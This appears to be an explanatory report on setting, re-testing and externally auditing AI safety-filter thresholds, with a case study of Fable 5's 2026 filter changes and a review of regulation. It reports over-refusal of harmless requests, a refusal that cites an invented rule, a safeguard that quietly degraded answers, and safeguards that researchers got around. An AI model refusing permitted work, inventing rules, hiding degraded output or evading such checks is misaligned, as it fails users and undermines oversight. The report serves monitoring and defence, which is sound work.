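Only the order of the highest scores matters, so people can read the hundred or so top-scoring exchanges and remove any violations, rather than label all 50,000. They should also look for ties, because if 200 harmless exchanges share the 50th-highest score, a threshold at that score blocks all of them.

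Another sample would give a slightly different threshold. The true false-positive rate at the chosen score has a standard error of about √k / N, or 0.014 percentage points here, so the rate is probably between about 0.07% and 0.13%. With only 5,000 exchanges, the threshold would be the 5th-highest score and the range would be about 0.03% to 0.20%, which reaches the operator's limit. Getting the rate within 10% of the target requires a k of about 400, which takes 400,000 exchanges.

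The operator can't check the new threshold on the same 50,000 exchanges, because it was set to block exactly 50 of them. The check requires other harmless items. The operator also has to measure recall again, because raising the threshold can only lower it. If the classifier misses 22 of 400 fresh violating items, recall is 94.5%, just above the 94% the operator requires before leaving the classifier for three months. If it misses 36, recall is 91%, which means the classifier has become worse at telling violations from harmless exchanges and the operator has to retrain it.

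Cunningham and colleagues set their WildChat thresholds this way. In their two-stage system, they did so only for the stronger classifier, and set the first classifier's threshold to flag the vast majority of attacks from their own tests.

### Shadow run and release

A shadow run of a new threshold needs hardly any software if the classifier is unchanged, because the operator can apply the new threshold to scores already in the log. A retrained classifier has to run alongside the old one for a while.

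Reviewers learn most from the exchanges on which the two versions disagree. Suppose the old and new classifiers each flag about 1,095 exchanges a day and agree on 800 of them, which leaves about 590 a day to read. If, over a week, reviewers find 49 violations that only the old classifier flagged and 14 that only the new one flagged, the new one catches 5 fewer a day. With about 100 violations a day, its recall is 5 points lower. Reviewers don't need to search for violations that both versions miss, because those don't affect the difference.

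A shadow run doesn't show how attackers will respond, since they can't learn to evade a filter that isn't blocking anything. It also gives incomplete results for a classifier that scores replies. If the old version blocks a request, the model writes no reply for the new version to score, and if the request goes to a fallback model, the new version can only score that model's reply.

The operator can then release the new version to, say, 5% of traffic. In the example, this is 50,000 exchanges a day, with about 55 blocks. If wrongful blocks doubled, total blocks would rise to about 105, and the operator would notice within a day. But this traffic contains only about 5 violations a day, too few to show a loss of recall, so recall has to be measured on the labelled test.

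The operator should keep the old model, classifier and threshold together so that it can roll back to all three. Restoring the old threshold alone would bring back the mismatch that caused the problem. If a provider has already retired the old model, the operator needs another temporary measure, such as sending doubtful requests to a fallback.

The as-left result should come from the live system after release, because some servers may still have the old settings. In the example, the operator can send every route a harmless probe that scores 0.55. The old threshold of 0.50 would block it and the new one of 0.62 should allow it, so any route that blocks the probe hasn't received the change.

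### Why frequent adjustment adds error

Resetting the threshold after every test carries each test's chance error into the system. Suppose the false-positive rate is exactly 0.1% and would stay there if the threshold were left alone. A test with error e₁ gives 0.1% + e₁. If the operator moves the threshold to cancel the apparent deviation, the true rate becomes 0.1% − e₁, and the next test gives 0.1% − e₁ + e₂. The results now have twice the variance they would have had without the adjustments, and the true rate, which had been constant, also varies.

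For example, if the operator reset the threshold every month to the 15th-highest score among 15,000 harmless items, the true false-positive rate would range from about 0.06% to 0.16%. The rate would exceed the 0.14% action limit about one month in 14, even if neither the classifier nor the traffic had changed. In months when the rate was near 0.06%, recall would be close to its 90% limit.

The remedy is to leave the threshold alone while both results are inside their action limits. If several tests in a row give slightly high results and nobody has released a change in the meantime, the operator can pool them to see whether the rise is real.

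### How complaints loosen a filter step by step

Over-adjustment moves a threshold at random, while complaints push it in one direction, since nearly all of them are about wrongful blocks.

Suppose the team in the example responds to complaints every three months by raising the threshold enough to remove a fifth of the wrongful blocks. After three rounds, wrongful blocks have fallen from 1,000 a day to about 510, but recall has also fallen, from 95% to 93%, then 91%, then 88%. If the team tests each version on 400 new items and compares it only with the previous version, chance alone produces differences of 1.7 points or more about a third of the time. The team could therefore mistake each loss of two or three points for chance variation, even though together the losses take recall below the required 90%.

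Comparing each version with the original limits makes this less likely. The minimum as-left recall of 94% should have stopped the first increase, although a classifier with a true recall of 93% would still pass a 400-item test about a quarter of the time. Testing the same items before and after the change is more reliable. Raising a threshold can't turn a miss into a catch, so a two-point loss in recall appears as about eight new misses. Reviewers can read those eight exchanges and decide whether fewer complaints are worth letting them through.

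### An automatic repair that stopped working silently

Some researchers have tried to automate repairs so that a system can recover soon after a drift alarm. Leong tested weighted conformal prediction, which needs no new labels. It changes the level of certainty required for the system to accept a classifier's decision, without changing the classifier's scores.

The method starts with examples that people labelled earlier. For each one, it computes

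αᵢ = 1 − (the probability the classifier gave to the correct label),

and finds the value q that 90% of the αᵢ don't exceed. For a new exchange, it keeps each label, "harmful" or "harmless", whose own value of 1 minus the probability is at most q. If exactly one label remains, the system uses it. If both or neither remain, the system abstains, and a person or another classifier has to decide. As long as new traffic resembles the labelled examples, the labels that remain include the right one about 90% of the time. This share is the coverage.

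After an alarm, the method gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new traffic, which is meant to restore coverage. It trains a logistic regression to tell old embeddings from new ones, uses the result to give each old example a weight between 0.1 and 10, and recalculates q.

The repair did almost nothing for three of Leong's four classifiers. The regression separated old examples from new ones perfectly, so essentially all 300 old examples got the minimum weight of 0.1, and equal weights have the same effect as no weights. When the new traffic consisted of paraphrased harmful prompts, Llama Guard's coverage fell from 89% to 17.5%, and the repair raised it only to 19%. DeBERTa was the one classifier without this problem, and the repair raised its coverage from 39.5% to 78.5%. The software gave no error message in any of these cases.

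This happened because the regression had only 500 examples, too few for embeddings of 768 to 4,096 dimensions. Leong also split unchanged traffic into two groups at random and trained a regression on Text-Moderation's embeddings to tell the groups apart. It had memorised its training examples, assigning 94% of them to the right group but doing no better than chance on others.

Leong then reduced the embeddings to 32 dimensions, keeping the directions in which they varied most. On public jailbreaks, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 64 dimensions, ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again. Leong did not repeat the coverage test on other kinds of traffic.

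Even the successful results are hard to interpret because all the old examples were harmless and all the new ones harmful. Leong also didn't count abstentions, and a system that always keeps both labels has 100% coverage without ever deciding anything. An operator who tries this method should monitor how often it abstains and how many weights are at the minimum.

### A repair loop with a gate

Sandoval and Topcu built a more cautious system that labels new examples and tests each repair before accepting it. It uses the small estimators described earlier to estimate, from a classifier's internal state, the chance that its decision is correct. If that chance is below 50%, the system reverses the decision. Retraining the estimators can therefore repair the system's decisions without changing the classifier.

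When the drift monitor raises an alarm, the loop works as follows:

1. It records the current mixture of traffic and gets labels for 300 items from that mixture.
2. It retrains and recalibrates the estimators on those items.
3. It tests the result on 300 other labelled items, which form the gate. The repair passes if recall is at most 5 points below its level before the drift and the share of harmless items blocked is at most 5 points above.
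4. If the repair fails, the loop gets another 300 labels and tries again, up to four times in all. After that, it hands the problem to engineers, who retrain the classifier.

The test used 100 episodes of simulated drift like those in the monitoring experiment. The loop restored the earlier standard in 79 episodes, 64 of them on the first attempt, with a median of 600 labels. When Sandoval and Topcu let it use all the data they had, it succeeded in 87, so raising the limit on labels would not have helped in the other 13.

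"Restored" here means that the repair passed the gate, and the gate was imprecise. Its recall figures had a standard error of 3 to 7 points, while the tolerance was 5. With a standard error of 5 points, a repair that left recall 8 points too low would pass about a quarter of the time, and one that restored it fully would fail about a sixth of the time. Judging by the label counts, all four attempts in an episode appear to have used the same gate items, which gives a poor repair several chances to pass. In 35 of the 79 successful episodes, the new estimators had no better recall on separate data than the ones they replaced. Some of those repairs were probably unnecessary adjustments of the kind described above.

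Sandoval and Topcu retrained the classifier itself in one of the failed episodes. Recall rose by about 6 points, but four of the five retrained versions blocked too many harmless items. After they refitted the estimators to the new classifier, all five versions met the standard on a large test set. Retraining a classifier changes its scores, so anything that depends on those scores needs adjusting too.

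The running example would need a much stricter gate, because a 5-point increase in its false-positive rate would mean about 50,000 more wrongful blocks a day. The loop suits systems where violations are common and labels are easy to get, and even in those systems a person should review repairs that barely pass.

### Two refusal rates that are hard to compare

Anthropic's filters against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons show how hard it can be to compare a system before and after a change. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported that the first version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. That is about 19 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 points. In Cunningham and colleagues' month-long shadow run, the later system flagged 0.05% of production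 traffic.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents this as an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries. But the 0.05% includes every query the system flagged, harmful or not. The two figures also come from different years, and one counts conversations while the other counts queries. When Cunningham and colleagues measured their own version of the older system on production traffic, it refused 0.073%, and compared with that the drop is about 32%.

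Cunningham and colleagues published evidence about misses alongside the refusal rates. They paid people to attack each system and counted the attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. They found 13 such attacks in 695,000 attempts on the older system and one in 198,000 on the new one. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since a system as weak as the older one would have about a 12% chance of allowing at most one success in 198,000 attempts.

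### Claude Fable 5 from June to September 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, together with Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for vetted partners. When classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the system sent it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it had tuned these filters cautiously and they acted in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It deliberately blocks some harmless requests as a "safety margin", which it made larger than for earlier models. The filters caught nearly all biology requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the fallback the day after launch, though it got a normal answer soon afterwards.

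At first, one safeguard made Fable 5 give worse answers, without telling the user, when a request seemed to concern the development of advanced language models. After an outcry, Anthropic announced on the evening of June 10 that these requests would also visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company explained that a hidden filter can be narrower, and so make fewer false positives, because attackers can't probe it. But a hidden filter also deprives the operator of appeals, because users can't report a wrongful block they don't know about.

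On June 12, the US government placed export controls on both models after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new cyber classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

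Anthropic changed the biology filter in early August. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted internal and external experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could now ask about lab results or symptoms with far fewer interruptions, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5.

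On September 1, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with looser cyber filters. The company said users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session on average, as quoted by Logan Kelly on the blog of the software vendor Waxell. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* links the change to complaints from developers, some of whom wanted to depend less on Claude partly because of these interventions.

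### Were the changes good recalibrations?

Anthropic's repairs in July and August suited the problems. In July, the problem was one known technique, and the company trained a classifier to block it. In August, the problem was the policy, because Anthropic had deliberately launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Raising the old classifier's threshold would probably have let through more dangerous requests along with the harmless ones. Anthropic instead rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier, which took more work but made it more feasible to separate the two.

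The published measurements are less convincing than the choice of repairs. The July figure of over 99% is recall for a single technique and doesn't measure performance against other attacks. Anthropic adds that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong, but it doesn't give error rates from those tests or say how many more harmless requests the new classifier flagged.

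Anthropic says it verified that the retrained biology classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. The announcement gives no miss rate, and "generally" could mean 99% or 90%. At launch, the company had described attempts to break the safeguards in some detail. A bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. Repeating those tests on the August classifier and publishing the results would have shown whether it was still as hard to evade.

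Without a miss rate, the 85% drop in fallbacks is not enough to determine how accuracy changed. Suppose the old filter sent the weaker model 900 harmless biology requests a day and 100 that Anthropic wanted to block. After an 85% drop, 150 of those 1,000 requests would remain. They could be 50 harmless requests and all 100 that Anthropic wanted to block, which would be a great improvement. They could also be 135 harmless requests and only 15 that Anthropic wanted to block, in which case the filter would miss 85 that it used to catch. Anthropic's check makes such a large loss unlikely.

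The new rules also changed what counts as an error. Anthropic intended simple biology questions to trigger a fallback in June, but considered this a mistake in August. Part of the 85% therefore reflects a decision to permit more, which may have been sensible, rather than a classifier that makes fewer errors under the same policy. Press reports missed this distinction. Punto Informatico's *Fable 5* reported the figure as 85% fewer harmless queries blocked, and Kelly's article reported the 60% drop in cyber interventions as 60% fewer false positives.

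The share of sessions with a fallback also doesn't determine the share of requests with one. If 5% of sessions had a fallback, the rate per request would be 5% if every session had one request, but about 0.26% if every session had 20 and fallbacks were independent. In practice, they aren't independent. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a conversation stays on the weaker model after a switch unless the user changes back, and then the original request may trigger the filter again. A single wrongful flag can therefore hide later ones or produce several more.

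The September figure also lacks a clear baseline. Anthropic measured the 60% drop against Fable 5's earlier filters, which it had tightened in July by an unpublished amount. If that change had doubled interventions from 10 to 20 per 100 sessions, a 60% cut would bring them to 8, only slightly below the level at launch. Anthropic's help page lists biology, distillation and language-model development as the categories with its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. Cybersecurity isn't on that list, and the page gives no rates.

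Neither the July nor the August announcement mentions a shadow run, so it is unclear whether Anthropic did one. The company keeps all traffic to Fable 5 for 30 days, so it could have run a new classifier on the previous month's requests. It released the biology update in stages, first in its own products and later on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms. A staged release limits the damage from a bad update if someone checks the early results.

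There were good reasons to loosen the filters. They had been made too broad on purpose, and a wrongful fallback inconveniences a user less than a refusal, since another capable model usually answers. But two loosenings within a month, under pressure from customers, can also push a filter below its required recall even if neither change looks serious on its own. Anthropic could check for this by running the same set of harmful requests through the June, July, August and September versions and comparing how many each one missed.

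## Checking a provider's thresholds from outside

Anthropic can compare every version of its filters, but customers, researchers and most regulators can only send requests to the current system and read its answers. Such tests can show whether a provider's refusals have changed, but rarely why, and they reveal very little about how many dangerous requests get through.

### What stays fixed under a fixed model name

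A model's name can stay the same while the system behind it changes, which customers may not expect. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, reviewed the public documents of five model developers and one hosting company. No contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same or that the company would announce changes. Anthropic made the firmest promise about fixed model versions, but that promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, for example, it had a new filter but the same weights. OpenAI states that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year, which can alter a model's output. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, though customers could still use the old name.

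Companies don't always keep to their own notice periods either. In the two cases Facchini could check, OpenAI and Mistral gave three months' notice before retiring a model, although their policies stated six.

Facchini also tested one fixed version of GPT-4.1 on September 14, 2025 and again a year later. Each time, the model made 5,400 decisions about whether to invest in a start-up and how much. The prompts differed only in the founder's name, gender and university. Facchini measured nine effects, such as how much more money the model gave to founders from elite universities. Taken together, the effects differed between the two tests with a p-value of 0.005, which is the chance of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed. No single effect changed convincingly on its own.

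The advantage for elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations over the year. Five weeks later it was 0.38, so the yearly drop was much larger than the short-term variation. The experiment measured bias, not refusals, and the 2025 records lack the model name that OpenAI returned with each answer. Even so, the result is a good reason not to rely on a year-old test just because the model's name is the same.

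### A test that a customer can run

1. **Choose the prompts.** Most of a set of, say, 500 should be borderline, because those are the prompts whose outcome changes when a threshold moves slightly. The rest should be clearly harmless or clearly forbidden, to reveal gross faults. The wording must never change.
2. **Pin the settings.** Use a dated model version, not a general name that always points to the newest one. Keep the system prompt, temperature (which controls how random the replies are), reasoning effort, reply limit, account and hosting company the same.
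3. **Repeat each prompt.** Send it five times, for example, in random order. In one of Facchini's experiments, the pitches ran in a fixed order, so differences between pitches were inseparable from changes during the run.
4. **Record how each request ended.** Keep filter blocks, written refusals, partial answers, full answers and switches to a fallback model apart. Save the error codes and the model name that the provider returns.
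5. **Compare each prompt with itself.** Look for prompts whose usual outcome has changed since the last test.

The same model can have different filters depending on which company hosts it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Azure runs OpenAI's models with default content filters that OpenAI's own service doesn't have.

Suppose a customer runs the 500 prompts in January and again in April, and the model refuses 150 the first time and 160 the second. If the two runs had used different prompts, this increase could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.5). Because the prompts are the same, the customer can focus on those whose outcome changed, as in an operator's re-test on unchanged items. Here 12 are newly refused and 2 are newly answered.

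If nothing had changed at the provider, each of these 14 would have been equally likely to switch in either direction. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 is therefore

p = 2 × [C(14,12) + C(14,13) + C(14,14)] / 2¹⁴ = 2 × (91 + 14 + 1) / 16,384 ≈ 0.013,

where C(14,12) is the number of ways to choose 12 prompts out of 14. This is the exact form of McNemar's test. The factor of 2 covers equally uneven splits the other way, because the customer would also want to know about a looser threshold.

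The calculation treats the 14 prompts as independent. If the 12 new refusals are all versions of one question about medication, they are closer to one observation than to twelve. In Facchini's results, for example, the fall in the advantage for elite universities looked significant when every answer was counted separately (p = 0.029 after correction for the nine effects) but not when the 36 founder names were the units of analysis (p = 0.585).

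*RADE* (2026) defines a simple measure of drift between one version of a system and the next, which can also reveal a shift between filter blocks and written refusals:

D = the probability that a prompt's outcome differs between the two versions.

In the example, D is 14/500, or 2.8%. If another 20 prompts moved from written refusals to filter blocks, the total number of refusals would stay the same, but D would rise to 6.8%. A high D can reflect better outcomes as well as worse ones, so someone has to read the prompts whose outcomes changed. D also doesn't count changes within an outcome, such as a full answer that becomes vague.

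### Chance differences and repeated tests

A prompt that the model refuses 75% of the time has a 38% chance of giving different outcomes in two runs, even if nothing has changed. Comparing the majority outcomes of two sets of five runs cuts this to 19%. These random switches go in both directions and make a real shift harder to detect. If 25 prompts were newly refused and 15 newly answered, the net increase would still be ten, but the p-value would be about 0.15. With five runs of each of 500 prompts, the test still has 500 observations, not 2,500, because runs of the same prompt are not independent.

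Randomness can also affect a whole run. In Facchini's September 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol, the advantage for elite universities rose from 0.27 standard deviations in the first half of the run to 0.42 in the second. McNemar's test doesn't account for this kind of variation, so the customer should start by running the full set twice within about a week. The number of switches between those two runs shows roughly how much the results vary without a known update.

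Frequent tests raise the risk of a false alarm, just as tests of many groups do. With weekly tests at the 5% level, the risk reaches 93% in a year if the results are independent. With monthly tests, a simple correction is to require a p-value below 0.05/12, or about 0.004. A split of 12 to 1 (p ≈ 0.003) would meet that threshold, but 12 to 2 would not. For separate tests of several topics, the Holm correction that Facchini used is less strict. With m topics, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. A customer can check a result like 12 to 2 with a reserve set of similar prompts that was also run in January. Prompts written after the change can't confirm it, because they have no earlier results for comparison.

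A cheaper method can help testers decide when to run the whole set. Some providers return log probabilities, which show how likely each word of the reply was under the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that these can reveal changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning. But they were available from only 23% of the model endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. The method also detects changes that don't affect refusals.

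### Three months of refusals on social issues

Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, ran a test of this kind from July to September 2025. They chose 421 topics, most from the Pew Research Center's list of research topics and 20 from research on Chinese censorship, and matched them to 3,121 Wikipedia pages. Every two weeks, they asked GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and, after its release in August, GPT-5 to repeat the text of each page. They gave DeepSeek the pages in both English and Chinese, and they sent the pages to OpenAI's moderation classifier every week.

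GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the Wikipedia pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. DeepSeek refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese, and the moderation classifier flagged 2.4%. Rates varied widely by topic. DeepSeek refused about 31% of pages on topics that are sensitive in China, while GPT-5 refused 0.4%. Since Wikipedia pages are nearly all harmless, these figures measure wrongful refusals, not recall.

Dai and colleagues found two changes that OpenAI had not announced. Between August 18 and September 1, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5 and the moderation classifier showed no such increase. In the week of September 2, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from 0% to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% about a week later.

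These percentages are less conclusive than they sound because each topic had at most ten pages. The rise for Israel involved no more than four additional pages, and the rise for abortion on GPT-5 involved two. Four new refusals with no change in the other direction give a paired p-value of 0.125. With 421 topics, a few such increases would be likely by chance.

Dai and colleagues followed up on abortion by sending four pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. The model refused "History of abortion" every time. It openly refused "Abortion" 88 times and evaded the request the other 12. It never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page included for comparison. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular rounds. The new refusals of the first two pages were therefore not due to chance, but a single run could easily be misleading about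 a borderline page. The researchers had no sets of 100 runs from before September, so the size of the increase is unknown. They conclude only that refusals about abortion probably increased.

The paper notes that the changes coincided with ceasefire talks in Gaza and a Texas bill on abortion medication, but acknowledges that any link is speculative. An unrelated update could have had the same effect.

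Two choices of method also make the rates harder to compare over time. Almost 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the page, and from August 15 the researchers shortened such pages and tried again, which would lower the refusal rate even if the model stayed the same. They also used lists of phrases from each model's first round to identify written refusals, so they could have missed refusals with new wording. The overall rate combines GPT-5's error codes with its written refusals, so anyone who wants to know whether a filter or the model changed has to check the individual responses.

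### Linking a safety test to the running system

Outsiders need to know whether a provider's published safety tests apply to the system that is running now. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, an audit presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examined the public documents of seven model developers and six hosting companies. To meet the audit's full "chain-of-custody" criterion, the documents must identify the exact version that the developer tested, let users see which version is answering them, and explain when a change in behaviour leads to a new evaluation or limits an earlier safety claim. None of the 13 providers met the full criterion.

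The audit also included four small experiments on live systems, called deployment probes. They looked at:

- whether a model steers the user towards something safer without refusing;
- whether DeepSeek V3 behaves differently at different endpoints;
- whether one deployment behaves differently in different languages;
- whether answers change over 30 days when the settings keep randomness to a minimum.

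Behaviour could vary in all four respects. The 30-day experiment is closest to the procedure above, but it used randomness-reducing settings instead of repeated runs. Such settings make differences easier to notice but don't prevent the provider from changing the model. Because the public documents didn't link the running systems to tested versions, the researchers couldn't attribute the differences to a particular cause.

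Abraham and Bucknall reached a similar conclusion in a separate study of nine developers and seven hosts. Seven of the developers published numerical safety results, but only Anthropic identified the exact version it had tested, and only partly. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the system that produced an answer was the one in the published evaluation. Only two of the nine developers flagged safety-relevant changes in their release notes.

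It is technically possible for an outside evaluator to check whether a provider's thresholds have changed. The hosting company Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash, a short code computed from its contents, so an evaluator can check later that the deployment is still the same. For this check to cover refusals, a provider would have to include its filters and thresholds in the hash.

Outside testing can also conflict with a provider's terms of service. Six of the nine developers either restrict benchmarking (comparing the performance of different models) or forbid competitive uses in language broad enough to cover benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research or auditing.

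### What the answers can't reveal

An outsider who detects a change can seldom identify its cause, and asking the model doesn't help. *The name is not the model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one route to a model where about one in ten refusals cited a "STRICT REFUSAL" rule. The logged prompt contained no such rule, and the caller couldn't tell whether the model had invented it or a hidden software layer had added it.

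Comparing the style of the answers can also mislead. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *AgentProv* that a provider's hidden system prompt can change a model's text so much that a test wrongly indicates that the provider has swapped the model. Their method compares how often the model calls each available tool. It detected every swap among 630 pairs of models, but raised false alarms in 7% of cases where a system prompt had been added to the same model. A customer whose prompts show a split of 12 to 2 should therefore report that refusals changed, not that the provider replaced the model.

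The most serious gap in customers' tests is recall for the most dangerous requests, meaning the share of them that the provider refuses or blocks. An ordinary customer can't responsibly send realistic requests for help with a biological weapon. Doing so could break the provider's terms or get the account banned, and only specialists could judge whether an answer was dangerous. Customers therefore test with milder prompts, such as questions about medication, and a stable threshold for those is no evidence that the threshold for weapons requests hasn't changed.

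Paired comparisons also detect only change. If a filter misses half of all dangerous requests in January and the same half in April, the comparison shows no drift. Outsiders don't see live traffic either, so they can't look for violations that real users get past the filter. Only the provider, or evaluators working with its permission, can measure recall for these harms.

*Hair-Trigger Alignment*, also from ICML 2026, shows with a proof and experiments that even thorough tests of a model's visible responses can't reliably determine whether it will stay aligned after an update.

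### What the rules require

Outsiders can't measure recall themselves, so they rely heavily on what rules require of providers. The main European and American rules set no minimum recall or maximum false-positive rate for a chatbot's filters, and they impose no general duty to publish a changed threshold.

The EU AI Act sets accuracy rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of medical devices. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout a system's life, and the provider must state the level in the instructions for use. Article 72 requires providers to monitor performance after a system goes on the market. Neither article sets a minimum accuracy figure or a test interval, and a general chatbot's misuse filter usually falls outside the high-risk category.

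The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026. It postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, including the one on accuracy, to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. However, monitoring and incident reporting requirements began to apply to AI in certain regulated products on August 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems*. Some providers may therefore have to monitor accuracy well before the law requires a particular level of it. The European Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template that *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes as voluntary.

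**The EU code of practice for general-purpose models** is more relevant to chatbots. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Signatories send the EU's AI Office an updated safety report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and sooner if a material change undermines their earlier conclusions. But the code sets no interval for re-testing each filter and no recall level.

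Abraham and Bucknall object that European rules depend on words such as "material" and "substantial" without clearly defining them. They propose more specific triggers. A significant change in refusals on a fixed set of prompts would require a full re-evaluation, and smaller drift would require updated documentation. A provider that changed a classifier, system prompt or routing rule would have to disclose the change within a set time. Under the last rule, Anthropic would have had to report each new version of Fable 5's filters, though not necessarily their error rates.

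**The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)** has so far described the problem without prescribing a solution. NIST staff held three workshops and reviewed 87 papers for *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The report imposes no duties, and it lists as open questions how often to monitor, what should trigger a re-evaluation, and how to make continuing tests by third parties possible.

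Developers' safety frameworks are voluntary commitments that the companies can revise. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers they studied had documented substantial re-evaluations at major releases, but concluded that most governance frameworks don't clearly specify when a smaller change after release calls for a new evaluation or disclosure. In practice, the company decides how much to reveal. Anthropic, for example, published the drop in Fable 5's biology fallbacks without a miss rate.

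A legally fixed audit interval would not be enough. New York City requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools and accepts each result for up to a year. Facchini argues that re-audits should instead follow changes to the model, and that providers should have to announce those changes, because a provider can change its model the day after an audit. A maximum interval is still useful for catching changes that nobody reports, as it is for an operator's own re-tests.

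### Records to request

A regulator with legal powers, or a large customer with a suitable contract, can ask for evidence that answers alone don't provide.

| Record | What a reviewer can check |
| --- | --- |
| Dated log of changes to models, classifiers, thresholds, policies, templates and routing | Whether a re-test followed each important change |
| Required accuracy and action limits, with the dates when the provider set them | Whether the provider chose the limits before it saw the results |
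| As-found and as-left results of every re-test, with numbers of items and errors | How fast accuracy drifts, and whether any failed tests are missing |
| Source, age and labelling of the test items | Whether old blocks or leaked items make recall look too high |
| Results for each language, topic and product | Whether a good average hides a weak area |
| Probe results for each route, past outages and a list of exempt accounts | Whether standby mechanisms work everywhere, and how long failures lasted |
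| Reason for each threshold change, results on the same items before and after, and any shadow run | Whether complaints have gradually loosened a filter |
| Specialists' attack tests for the gravest harms, with hours, attempts, successes and the version tested | How hard the current safeguards are to evade |

Providers have a legitimate reason to keep exact thresholds and successful attacks confidential, because these details could help people evade the filters. A regulator can read these records in private and publish only its conclusions. To avoid relying on records the provider selects, the regulator can pick several changes at random from the provider's change log and ask for the complete file on each. It can also have the provider run a sealed set of prompts on the current and previous versions, with logs showing which layer, if any, stopped each prompt.

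Outside tests are more useful when the reviewer can compare them with the provider's change log. If refusals on the 500 prompts jump clearly in a week when the log lists no change, either the log is incomplete or something outside it affects the filters. The reviewer can then ask the provider to explain that week.
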